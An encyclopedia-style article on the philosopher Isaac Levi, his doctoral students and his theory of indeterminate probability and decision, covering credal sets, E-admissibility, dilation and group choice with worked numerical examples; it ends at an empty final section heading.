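# Isaac Levi's students and his influence on formal epistemology and decision theory

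## Levi's program and the people who took it up

Isaac Levi (1930–2018) was an American philosopher who worked on decision theory, the theory of knowledge and the foundations of statistics. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 1957 under the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, then taught in Cleveland until 1970 and at Columbia until he retired in 2007. His first book, *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated accepting a scientific hypothesis as a risky choice. *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and *Hard Choices* (1986) dealt with agents who cannot settle on a single probability or a single scale of values. His best-known students went into what philosophers now call formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study belief and evidence.

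Levi held that one standard of rational choice applies to action, inquiry and groups. His student Teddy Seidenfeld considers this use of decision theory the key to Levi's work. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Seidenfeld explains that a scientist deciding whether to accept a hypothesis faces a gamble. The hypothesis may be false, but a scientist who suspends judgment goes without the information it would supply. The stakes are cognitive, and Levi argued against the philosopher Richard Rudner that one should not confuse them with economic, ethical or political stakes, even though the reasoning has the same form.

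Levi held individuals and groups to the same standard of rationality. Economists have commonly supposed that a firm or a committee cannot meet the standard they set for a single person, since its members may disagree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. Levi changed the standard for individuals and groups alike, on the grounds that a single person can be as divided as a committee and that a set of probabilities and a set of utilities can represent the division in either case. He and Seidenfeld never agreed on how a group should respect the preferences its members share.

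### The standard theory and what Levi changed

The theory Levi started from is that of expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world. Take a bet that wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and let dollars stand for utilities. At a probability of 0.6 the bet has an expected utility of 0.6 × 55 − 0.4 × 45 = 15, so the agent should prefer it to declining, which is worth 0. Levi gave the name "strict Bayesian" to anyone who requires a rational agent to have exactly one probability function for such sums.

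Expected utility theory rests on two main axioms about preference, *ordering* and *independence*. Ordering requires that an agent be able to compare any two options and that the agent's preferences be transitive, so someone who prefers a job in Boston to one in Chicago, and the Chicago job to one in Denver, must prefer the Boston job to the Denver one. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. For example, someone who prefers a theatre ticket to a concert ticket must also prefer a coin toss between the theatre ticket and a book to a coin toss between the concert ticket and the same book. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent who obeys both axioms, along with a technical axiom of continuity, chooses among lotteries as if maximizing expected utility. Levi denied that rational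 agents must satisfy ordering.

He also distinguished *full belief* from other kinds of belief. An agent who fully believes a proposition takes it as certain, so its falsity is not a serious possibility for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief gives the example of engineers who take the physics of rigid bodies for granted when they model the stress on a bridge. An agent can treat a proposition as beyond doubt for present purposes and still find good reason to give it up later.

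For questions that an agent's full beliefs leave open, Levi used a *credal set*, the set of probability functions that represents the agent's uncertainty when no single function does. Suppose an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set may then contain every function that gives red a probability of 1/3, black anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest.

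Levi linked the two parts of a belief state, full beliefs and a credal set, by a rule that determines the second from the first. He called this rule a confirmational commitment. Two people with the same full beliefs can therefore have different credal sets without either being incoherent. Separating the rule from the beliefs also lets one ask whether someone whose probabilities shifted learned something or adopted a different rule. Levi thought strict Bayesians suppressed this question.

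Levi also required a credal set to be convex, that is, to contain every weighted average of its members. He thought an agent undecided between two probability functions should not rule out any compromise between them in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not spell out his reasons for this requirement clearly. Seidenfeld came to reject it.

### Imprecise and indeterminate probability

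Levi distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that a set of probabilities can represent. In *imprecise* probability, the agent has, or ought to have, a single degree of belief, but nobody has measured it finely enough. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 21.4 degrees leaves open temperatures from about 21.35 to 21.45, though the room has only one temperature. In *indeterminate* probability, the case Levi cared about, the agent has no commitment to any single number, and the set completely describes the agent's uncertainty.

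Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, borrowed an image from the statistician I. J. Good to make the point. Picture the agent's state of belief as the contents of a black box. For a strict Bayesian the box contains one probability function, and a set of functions is a list of guesses about which one it is. Levi's claim was that the box itself may contain many functions, all of them permissible for use in computing expected utilities. (Whether Good really believed in a single hidden function is doubtful; he may have thought of it as a device for calculation.)

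Levi used the urn just described, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg, to show how this difference affects choices. The agent first chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. In a separate problem, the agent chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people take red in the first problem and black-or-yellow in the second, but no single probability supports both choices. If b is the probability of black, betting on red is better in the first problem only if b is below 1/3, and then red-or-yellow, with a probability of 1 − b, beats black-or-yellow, with a probability of 2/3.

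This argument applies to an agent whose probability is merely imprecise, because a single value of b must apply to both choices even if the agent does not know it. If b is indeterminate, each of the four bets is best in its own problem for some permissible value of b. Levi's rule of E-admissibility allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the set, so it permits the common pattern of choices. A strict Bayesian will reply that people who decline to name a value for b do not know their own degrees of belief. Levi answered that the refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant a number. His answer seems right about the urn, where the agent knows exactly which information is missing.

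The distinction also explains why Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist, could work with intervals and still oppose theories like Levi's. De Finetti proved that coherent probabilities for some events confine the probability of a further event to an interval. For instance, if A has a probability of 0.3 and B has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "A or B" must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Seidenfeld points out that de Finetti's agent must still use a single number within that interval. If the agent judges two options equally good, and they tie only at a probability of 0.65, the agent must use 0.65 in every other choice that depends on the same event. Levi's agent does not have to carry a single probability from one choice to the next.

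These ideas rest on Levi's more general contrast between commitment and performance. People inevitably forget, miscalculate and round off. When they do, they fail to live up to their commitments, but the commitments remain. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.33333 to each of three equally likely and exhaustive outcomes has probabilities that add up to 0.99999, which is a mistake by the standard that person accepts. Indeterminacy is a different commitment, which Levi thought even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have.

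The wider field has not adopted Levi's vocabulary. Since Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, researchers have mostly used "imprecise" for both cases. At the first international symposium on the subject, Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, chose not to argue over the terms but kept his own usage. Twenty years later, Seidenfeld (2019), in *Isaac Levi*, told the same conference that its sponsoring society had chosen the wrong word for the "I" in its acronym and needed two "I"s.

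### Students

The Journal of Philosophy, which awards a prize in Levi's name, lists Seidenfeld, Horacio Arló-Costa and Eleonora Cresto among his doctoral students.

Seidenfeld studied inductive logic as an undergraduate at the University of Rochester under Henry Kyburg, who had his own theory of interval-valued probability. Kyburg sent him to Columbia, where he and Levi both arrived in the fall of 1970. In an interview with Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler, in *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (2022), Seidenfeld recalled that after Kyburg's teaching he found Levi's move to sets of probabilities "entirely natural". Decision theory was new to him. Levi was therefore not the only source of Seidenfeld's interest in sets of probabilities, but Seidenfeld's habit of testing them by the decisions they lead to seems to come from Levi.

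Levi's first assignment for Seidenfeld was to extend a 1967 proof by Good to interval-valued probabilities. Good had proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Seidenfeld found simple statistical cases where the extension fails if the agent updates the whole set of probabilities by Bayes's rule and then judges options by their lowest expected utility. Levi told Good, and by Seidenfeld's account this led to Good's 1974 note "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous". Some twenty years later, the same line of thought led to Seidenfeld's joint work on dilation, in which every possible outcome of an observation widens the probability interval for an event.

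Seidenfeld wrote his thesis on the statistics of R. A. Fisher under Levi and defended it in the fall of 1975. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh and at Washington University in St. Louis before joining the new philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. By then he had worked for six years with the Carnegie Mellon statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish, and the three wrote many of the papers that formalized Levi's ideas as theorems.

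Criticism between Levi and his students went in both directions. In 1980 Levi allowed a more lenient rule of choice than E-admissibility in certain special cases. He later withdrew the exception, crediting Seidenfeld's "benevolent criticism". In a message to the editors of Seidenfeld's Festschrift a few days before his death, Levi called Seidenfeld "one of my best students" and added that he might not always agree with him.

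Arló-Costa's mentors, according to Parikh and Helzner's *Obituary* (2012), were Carlos Alchourrón in Buenos Aires, who created the AGM theory of belief change with two others, and Levi and Rohit Parikh in New York. He received his doctorate from Columbia in 1997, joined Carnegie Mellon the same year, became a professor there, and died in 2011 at 54. He worked mainly on conditionals ("if A, then B"), the logic of belief, and reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. He later turned to bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and memory decide. In Carnegie Mellon University's obituary (2011), Seidenfeld highlights his insistence on explaining conditionals and claims of possibility through what agents believe, rather than through metaphysics as other philosophers did, and places him in the tradition of American pragmatism, to which Levi also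 belonged. Arló-Costa and Levi also published together, in 1995 with the philosopher Jessica Collins and in 2006 on giving up beliefs, according to the bibliography in Academic Tree's *Isaac Levi*.

Eleonora Cresto received her doctorate from Columbia in 2006 and works in Buenos Aires at the Universidad de San Andrés and at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. In *Eleonora Cresto*, she describes her field as formal epistemology, with recent papers on game theory and social choice and some writing on the philosophy of AI. At CONICET she studies how the preferences of individuals and groups depend on one another, a topic close to Levi's question about groups.

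Longer lists of Levi's students exist, but an entry in a genealogy is weak evidence of supervision. Academic Tree, a genealogy of researchers to which users can add names, includes the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (1996), Jon Olafsson (2000) and Avital Pilpel (2005). Shapiro certainly belonged to the same circle, since he and Arló-Costa wrote a paper on conditional logic for a 1992 conference on artificial intelligence, which appears in the bibliography at Philosophie.ch's *Scott J. Shapiro*. Academic Tree and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Isaac Levi* both also list Rush Stewart, but Columbia lists Collins as the advisor of Stewart's thesis, *Essays on Aggregation in Deliberation and Inquiry* (2017), and the CV of Stewart (2022) lists Levi as a member of the committee.

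### Interlocutors and a younger generation

Levi argued most closely with people he had known since the 1950s. Kyburg and Frederic Schick were fellow graduate students at Columbia. Kyburg agreed with Levi that probability judgments need not be single numbers, but disagreed with him for decades about how far one may depart from Bayesian rules. In a 1979 paper on self-knowledge and choice, Schick revived an old puzzle about foreseeing one's own decisions. Levi answered that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own options while they are still deliberating. Sidney Morgenbesser, first Levi's teacher and then his colleague, wrote a 1964 paper with him on belief and dispositions, and also chaired Seidenfeld's thesis committee. Morgenbesser insisted that one must know what question an inquiry is meant to answer, which Seidenfeld connects with Levi's view that the question helps determine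 the value of an answer.

Columbia held a memorial conference for Levi on 28 September 2019. The programme, listed on PhilEvents as *Isaac Levi Memorial Conference*, included Cresto, Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana as well as older colleagues such as Nils-Eric Sahlin, a Swedish philosopher who had long debated decision rules with Levi. Cresto spoke on indeterminate utilities, and Ojea Quintana on Levi's idea that people who disagree can begin a joint inquiry from the beliefs they share. Stewart and Ojea Quintana had already published two papers together on how to combine several people's probability judgments. The usual methods merge the judgments into one probability function, and several theorems show that no such method can have all the desirable properties. Stewart proved in his thesis that these properties are compatible if the group's opinion can be a set of probability functions.

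## Choosing when the options cannot be ranked

When an agent has a credal set instead of a single probability function, one option may have the higher expected utility for some functions in the set and a different option for the rest. The agent then has no ranking of the two. Levi's rule of E-admissibility still lets the agent rule some options out. An option a on a menu is E-admissible if, for some probability function p and some utility function u in the agent's sets,

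Σ p(s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(b, s) for every option b on the menu.

An agent whose sets contain one function each simply maximizes expected utility.

Several options often pass this test. Levi then let the agent apply a second test, *security*, which compares the remaining options by how badly they could turn out. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, betting on red and betting on black are both E-admissible. If the agent measures security by the lowest expected utility, red is worth a third of the prize and black might be worth nothing, so the agent bets on red. In the other problem, black-or-yellow is worth two-thirds of the prize, while red-or-yellow might be worth only a third, so the agent bets on black-or-yellow. Many people make these choices.

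Maher and Kashima (1991), in *On The Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory*, questioned how well the theory describes actual choices. Levi's distinction between commitment and performance is only a partly satisfying answer, because he also used the common choices in Ellsberg's problem to support his theory.

### Three rules applied to one example

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2003 paper that Levi co-wrote, compared E-admissibility with two rivals. *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin) ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the credal set and picks the highest. *Maximality*, which goes back to Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, rejects an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility for every probability in the set. Suppose the probability of an event E lies anywhere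 between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent can choose among three options, with payoffs in units of utility:

- A pays 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise.
- B pays 1 if E does not happen and 0 otherwise.
- C pays 0.4 in either case.

Under Γ-maximin the agent must take C, because A and B might each be worth only 0.25. Under E-admissibility the agent may take A or B but not C, because whatever the probability of E, either A or B is worth at least 0.5, so C is never best. Under maximality the agent may take any of the three. C is allowed because neither A nor B beats it throughout the interval. C beats A when the probability of E is below 0.4 and beats B when it is above 0.6.

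The strongest reason for rejecting C is that the agent could flip a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This mixture is worth 0.5 whether or not E happens, and if it is added to the menu, maximality also excludes C. The economist David Pearce proved in 1984 that whenever an option is not best for any probability, some mixture of the other options beats it in every state. Walley showed that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the menu contains every mixture of its options and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues found that they can disagree when part of the boundary is missing.

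A common test of rationality is whether an agent can be led into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. All three rules pass this test because they require an agent to accept a bet only when its expected gain is positive under every probability in the set. Any combination of such bets also has a positive expected gain, so it cannot lose in every state. Choosing among the rules therefore requires another argument, and Seidenfeld looked for one in decisions that unfold over time.

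### Ordering or independence

Γ-maximin assigns each option a single number, so it satisfies ordering, but it violates independence. In the example, the agent prefers C to A. Mixing each half and half with B reverses the preference, because the mixture of A and B is worth 0.5, while the mixture of C and B might be worth as little as 0.325. Levi's theory keeps independence and gives up ordering.

By 1988, many theorists had given up independence to allow for choices like those in Ellsberg's problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had done so in prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that giving up independence makes an agent's choices incoherent over time and that Levi's way of giving up ordering does not.

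Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, restate the argument in general terms. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a gamble on Y to the same gamble on X. Each gamble yields a third option, Z, if a certain chance event does not occur. An agent who waits to learn whether the event occurs will choose X if it does, so waiting amounts to taking the gamble on X. The agent would therefore pay a small sum to commit to the gamble on Y before learning anything.

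Seidenfeld later illustrated the point with a coin. Let D be a bet that becomes A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and let Dr be the reverse. The coin has nothing to do with E, so D is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E. The agent can either

- buy D now for 0.40, which is worth 0.10, or
- see the coin first, and then buy D or Dr for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05.

Seeing the coin is free and lowers the price of the bet. But if the coin lands heads, D becomes the same as A, so its value goes from 0.5 to anything between 0.25 and 0.75, an instance of dilation. At a price of 0.35, the agent might lose 0.10. Dr becomes the same as B and carries the same risk. A Γ-maximin agent therefore takes the 0.05, and would do the same after tails. Foreseeing this, the agent values the chance to see the coin at 0.05 and buys D now, paying 0.05 more than the later price to avoid free information.

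Seidenfeld claimed that E-admissibility avoids this result. For any single value of P(E), the better of A and B is worth at least 0.5. Seeing the coin and then buying the better bet is therefore worth at least 0.15, more than the 0.10 from buying D now. Seeing the coin seems better under every probability in the credal set.

This calculation assumes that, for each value of P(E), the agent will later make the choice that is best for that value. But A and B are both E-admissible after the coin has landed, so the agent might choose A whether it lands heads or tails. That course is worth only P(E) − 0.35, which is less than 0.10 whenever P(E) is below 0.45 and is a loss of 0.10 at worst. Bradley and Steele criticize Seidenfeld on these grounds, comparing the agent to a committee. Each member would vote to see the coin if that member alone could decide what to buy afterwards, but the whole committee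 will decide.

Bradley and Steele propose that each probability should assign a set of values to seeing the coin, one for each way the agent might go on to choose. At P(E) = 0.25 the values are −0.10 for ending with A both times, 0.40 for ending with B both times, and 0.15 for ending with one of each. For a given probability, one course is better than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest, so the agent may either see the coin or buy D now. They prove that an agent who follows maximality is never required to avoid free evidence, and note that the same is true of E-admissibility. Levi's rule therefore still differs from Γ-maximin, which sometimes requires the agent to pay to avoid free information, but the difference is smaller than Seidenfeld claimed because Levi's rule can permit the agent to do so.

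### Replies to Seidenfeld

*Economics and Philosophy* published two replies to Seidenfeld in 1988. According to the *Editors' Note*, Edward McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Peter Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory.

McClennen (1988), a defender of what he called resolute choice, responded in *Ordering and Independence*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if another choice looks better when the time comes. With the coin, a resolute Γ-maximin agent would plan to look and then buy D for 0.35. That plan is worth 0.15 in advance, and the agent would stick to it after the coin had landed. Steele's *Dynamic Decision Theory* contrasts McClennen's approach with the standard one, in which agents predict their later choices by reasoning backwards from the end of the decision. Resolute choice solves the problem if it is available, but its defenders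 need to explain why someone should follow an old plan against their present preferences.

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), Hammond modeled decisions as branching trees of choices and chance events. He argued that only the available consequences should matter, so rearranging a tree without changing what the agent can achieve should not change what it is rational to do. He derived both ordering and independence from this principle and related assumptions. His argument therefore rules out both Levi's theory and Γ-maximin.

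In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele (2010) criticizes Hammond's argument and offers a replacement in which agents who violate the axioms accept a series of bets that loses for certain. She argues that Seidenfeld's argument still matters for philosophers who doubt that such sure losses show irrationality. She thinks it is more persuasive than his critics realized and that it depends on how agents should treat future choices between options they find equally good.

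Seidenfeld had assumed that a plan remains acceptable if one replaces a later option with another that the agent will then find equally good. A Γ-maximin agent finds A and B each exactly as good as a sure 0.25. But replacing the bets with a sure 0.25 after the coin lands lowers the value of D before the flip from 0.5 to 0.25. Levi's agent does not face this problem in the same form. That agent may choose either A or a sure 0.4 but is not indifferent between them, because both choices would still be permissible if the sure payment rose to 0.41.

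An opponent of independence can object that the assumption about replacing options presupposes what Seidenfeld wanted to prove. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Rejoinder*, gave a separate proof of the assumption. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that this proof was invalid, and the two were still debating it when Rabinowicz (2000) published his rejoinder, *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. Seidenfeld then tried another argument, which assumes that preferences are stable over time. He constructed two options that an agent who violates independence must treat as permissible in the same sequential decision, even though the agent strictly prefers one of them.

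### Shared preferences in a group

In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a theorem that shows why a divided group might need Levi's sets of probabilities and utilities. Suppose two strict Bayesians have different probabilities and different utilities, but both prefer some outcome to another. Suppose also that the group they form must be a strict Bayesian and satisfy the *Pareto condition*, which requires the group to strictly prefer one option to another whenever both members do. The group can do this only by adopting one member's preferences outright.

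Suppose Ana and Ben might win a trip, a book or nothing. They each give the trip a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. Ana gives E a probability of 0.2 and the book a utility of 0.2, while Ben sets both at 0.8. The last column of the table shows a compromise that averages their views and sets both at 0.5.

| Option | If a coin lands heads | If it lands tails | Ana | Ben | Compromise |
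|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | The book if E, otherwise nothing | A 20% chance of the trip | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.225 |
| G | The trip if E, otherwise nothing | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben both prefer F, but someone with beliefs and values halfway between theirs would prefer G. F offers the book in place of the trip if E happens. Ana hardly minds because she thinks E is unlikely, and Ben hardly minds because he likes the book almost as much as the trip. The person halfway between them minds more, because they think E is more likely than Ana does and like the book less than Ben does.

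Other compromises fail as well. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a Bayesian group that satisfies the Pareto condition must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. If everyone gives the same reference outcome a utility of 0, this means that for every state s and outcome x,

p(s) · u(x) = α · p₁(s) · u₁(x) + β · p₂(s) · u₂(x),

where p and u belong to the group and the weights α and β are not negative. Adding up over all states gives u = αu₁ + βu₂. Substituting this into the equation gives

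α · [p(s) − p₁(s)] · u₁(x) + β · [p(s) − p₂(s)] · u₂(x) = 0.

Since the two members' utilities are not multiples of each other, each term must be zero. If both weights were positive, p would have to equal both p₁ and p₂, which are different. One weight is therefore zero, and the other member dictates.

### The dispute over convexity

Levi and Seidenfeld both concluded that a group need not have a single probability and a single utility, but they built the group's sets differently. As Seidenfeld describes Levi's construction, the group takes its members' probabilities and all the averages of them, does the same separately for their utilities, and combines every probability with every utility. Seidenfeld connects this independence of probabilities and values with a lesson Levi learned as a student, that "ought" does not follow from "is". The compromise between Ana and Ben belongs to Levi's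 set, so the group may choose G even though both prefer F.

Levi accepted this consequence and rejected the unrestricted Pareto condition. His position is attractive in this example because Ana and Ben agree on F only because they disagree about everything that bears on it. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish instead kept the Pareto condition and gave up convexity. They represent the group by two probability-utility pairs, Ana's and Ben's, with none in between.

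In 1995 the three authors generalized this approach in a representation theorem. They showed that a set of probability-utility pairs can represent strict preferences that satisfy independence and a form of continuity, even if those preferences leave some options unranked. According to Schervish and colleagues, the set need not be convex unless the agent has a single utility function. A technical drawback of the theorem is that the value of a prize may depend slightly on the state in which the agent receives it. For any margin of error, however small, the set contains a pair that gives each prize nearly the same utility across states whose total probability is nearly 1.

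Convexity causes trouble even when everyone agrees about utilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2007), imagine two experts advising on a patient who may have an allergy. One treatment is worth 1 if the patient is allergic and 0 otherwise, and the other is worth the reverse. The first expert gives an allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunny weather a probability of 0.2, while the second gives 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy. Each expert values the treatment they favor at 0.6. A third plan is to pay a fee of 0.01 and use the first treatment if it is sunny and the second if it is cloudy. Both experts value this plan at 0.55 and reject it.

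If we average the experts' probabilities, the two ordinary treatments are worth 0.5 each and the weather plan is still worth 0.55, so it becomes the best option. Averaging has introduced a correlation that neither expert believes in, because the probability of an allergy is now 0.5 overall but 0.56 if it is sunny. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* recounts a similar example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey of how convexity conflicts with judgments that two things are independent.

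This objection to Levi applies only when the agent chooses a whole plan at once. If the agent first decides whether to pay for the weather report and only then chooses a treatment, Seidenfeld and colleagues hold that paying is inadmissible with or without convexity, and they believe Levi would agree. The order of the choices therefore matters in their theory, contrary to Hammond's principle.

### Telling credal sets apart

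Strict preferences between pairs of options cannot show whether a credal set is convex. If one option has higher expected utility than another at two probabilities, it also has higher expected utility at every weighted average of them. An agent whose credal set for an event E is the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore has the same strict preferences between pairs as an agent whose set contains only the two endpoints.

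Larger menus do reveal the difference. Suppose both agents can choose a sure 0.5, a bet that pays 1 if E happens, or a bet that pays 1 if it does not. The agent with the whole interval may take any of the three, since they are all worth 0.5 when P(E) is 0.5. The agent with only the endpoints must reject the sure 0.5, because at each endpoint one of the bets is worth 0.75.

Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore based their theory on *choice functions*, which specify, for each menu, the options an agent may choose. Their axioms include a version of independence, which Γ-maximin violates. Another axiom requires that an option unacceptable on a menu with mixtures remain unacceptable when the mixtures are removed. Maximality violates this axiom because it permits choosing C from the menu of A, B and C, but not once the coin flip between A and B is added.

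They also proved that any two different credal sets permit different choices from some menu. They take a probability function p that belongs to only one of the sets, and let m be the smallest probability above zero that p gives to any state. If p gives no state a probability of zero, the menu consists of a sure payment of m and, for each state s, a bet that pays m/p(s) if s obtains and nothing otherwise. (States with zero probability require a slightly different bet.) According to p, every option is worth exactly m, so an agent whose set contains p may choose any of them. Any other probability function gives some state a higher probability than p does, which makes the bet on that state worth more than m. An agent whose set lacks p must therefore reject the sure payment.

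With two equally likely states, this construction yields the menu of a sure 0.5 and the two bets. An agent who rejects the sure 0.5 but would accept either bet cannot have a convex credal set. So Levi and Seidenfeld disagreed about which choices are rational, as well as about how to represent uncertainty.

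## Sets of probabilities in statistics and AI

Good's theorem about free evidence, which Levi had asked Seidenfeld to extend, compares choosing now with choosing after an observation. Bradley and Steele illustrate it with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones, and a fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. The agent may bet on black, gaining 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Without further information the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent who first learns which urn it is will bet on X and decline on Y, which is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. In general,

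Σ p(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ p(e) · EU(a | e),

where e runs over the possible findings and each maximum is over the options a. On the left the agent picks the best option after each finding, and on the right the agent must pick one option for all of them.

Suppose instead the agent knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black. Black still has a probability of 0.5, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn the marble will come from, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A Γ-maximin agent will then decline the bet and get nothing, so it would pay any sum below 1 not to learn which urn it is. The theorem fails because the agent assumes the worst separately in each case. If the marble comes from X, the agent assumes that X has no black marbles, and if it comes from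 Y, that Y has none, but both cannot be true because ten of the marbles are black.

### Dilation

In the second urn problem, the probability of black widens whichever urn the agent hears about. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this effect, dilation, in 1993, and developed it further with Timothy Herron, a graduate student in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon. An observation strictly dilates an event A if, for every possible outcome B,

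min P(A | B) < min P(A) ≤ max P(A) < max P(A | B),

where each minimum and maximum is over the credal set.

In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) give the example of a coin tossed twice. The agent knows that each toss is fair but not how the tosses are related. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 0.5. Once the agent sees the result of the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss might always match the first or always differ from it.

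Dilation depends on how A and B are correlated under the functions in the credal set. If they are negatively correlated under a function that gives A the lowest probability in the set, learning B lowers the minimum. If they are positively correlated under a function that gives A the highest probability, learning B raises the maximum. Strict dilation therefore occurs whenever the set contains functions of both kinds for every possible outcome B of the observation. If the observation has two outcomes and the set is convex and includes its boundary, dilation requires that A and B be independent under at least one function in the set.

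Wasserman and Seidenfeld also showed that an agent with indeterminate probabilities cannot escape dilation if independent coin tosses are available. The bet D in Seidenfeld's coin problem shows how. Its chance of winning is exactly 0.5 before the toss and as indeterminate as the probability of E afterwards. (If the interval for E does not contain 0.5, a second, biased coin can be used to construct an event whose interval does.)

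In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, the statistician Constantinos Goutis defended dilation, arguing that it reveals uncertainty that was already there. Someone who knows that both tosses are fair may still have no idea how likely two heads are, and the figure of 0.5 for the second toss hides this ignorance. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, add that an observation cannot dilate an event if the two are independent under every function in the credal set. They think the most striking examples in the literature seem paradoxical because critics assume this independence when describing the case and then use a credal set that lacks it. These replies explain the change in belief well, but they do not make it reasonable to pay to avoid evidence. That recommendation seems to be a fault of Γ-maximin.

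Another response is to change how agents update. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, and that doing so avoids dilation. But some alternatives to Bayes's rule allow the opposite effect, in which the interval of probabilities for an event A narrows whatever the agent learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) treats this as no less troubling than dilation, since knowledge then seems to come "out of thin air". *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes that applying Bayes's rule to every function in the set cannot have this effect if the observation has finitely many outcomes. The highest probability that any function in the set gives A is an average of the probabilities that function would give A after each outcome, so at least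 one outcome must leave it as high or higher.

### Levi against Kyburg

Kyburg avoided dilation by deriving probabilities from known frequencies. In a step called direct inference, he based the probability that an individual has some property on the frequency of that property in a class to which the individual belongs. Since an individual belongs to many classes, he needed a way to choose among them. A narrower class usually takes priority because it reflects more of what one knows. Kyburg's Strength Rule makes an exception when the frequency in the broader class is known more precisely, within a range strictly inside the range for the narrower one.

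Levi attacked this rule in 1977 with an example that Seidenfeld considers central to the dispute. An agent knows that 90% of Swedes are Protestants and that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. The agent also knows that the figure for Swedes in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%, but not which. The range from 85% to 95% contains 90%, so under Kyburg's rule the agent disregards the Malmö figures and assigns a probability of 0.90 to Petersen being a Protestant. The probability is still 0.90 if the agent learns that the Malmö figure is either 85% or 91%, or that it is either 85% or 95%. If the agent learns the exact figure, the probability equals that figure.

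No single probability function can give all these answers. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the Malmö figure is 85%, 91% and 95%. Then

0.85a + 0.91b = 0.90(a + b), so b = 5a,

0.85a + 0.95c = 0.90(a + c), so c = a.

Since the three must add up to 1, they are 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7. The overall probability that Petersen is a Protestant is (0.85 + 5 × 0.91 + 0.95)/7, or about 0.907, whereas Kyburg's rule gives 0.90. An agent who applies Bayes's rule but has no view about which Malmö figure is correct must accept a range from 0.85 to 0.95.

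In his calculation, Levi assumes that an agent's probabilities on different evidence must all come from one function by Bayes's rule. Kyburg did not accept this as a general requirement. He could also say that an agent who knows so little about Malmö has no good reason to abandon a well-established national figure. In his interview with Augustin and colleagues, Seidenfeld recalls finding as a student that a version of Good's theorem holds in Kyburg's theory because of the Strength Rule. In the problem of the mixed urns, for example, the rule keeps the probability of black at 0.5 after the agent learns which urn it is, because half of all the marbles are black and the proportion in that urn is unknown. But Pedersen and Wheeler note that information about conflicting and rather artificial classes can still make Kyburg's probabilities less precise.

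The same issue arises in Fisher's fiducial argument, the subject of Seidenfeld's thesis. Suppose a measurement X follows a normal distribution around an unknown quantity θ, with a standard deviation of 1, so that the error X − θ lies between −2 and 2 with probability about 0.95. Fisher concluded that after observing a value x, one may give the same probability to θ lying between x − 2 and x + 2, without a prior probability for θ. This step requires treating the observed value as irrelevant to the size of the error. Levi argued that the theories Kyburg and the statistician Arthur Dempster used to justify it conflict with Bayes's rule.

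### Robust statistics and clinical trials

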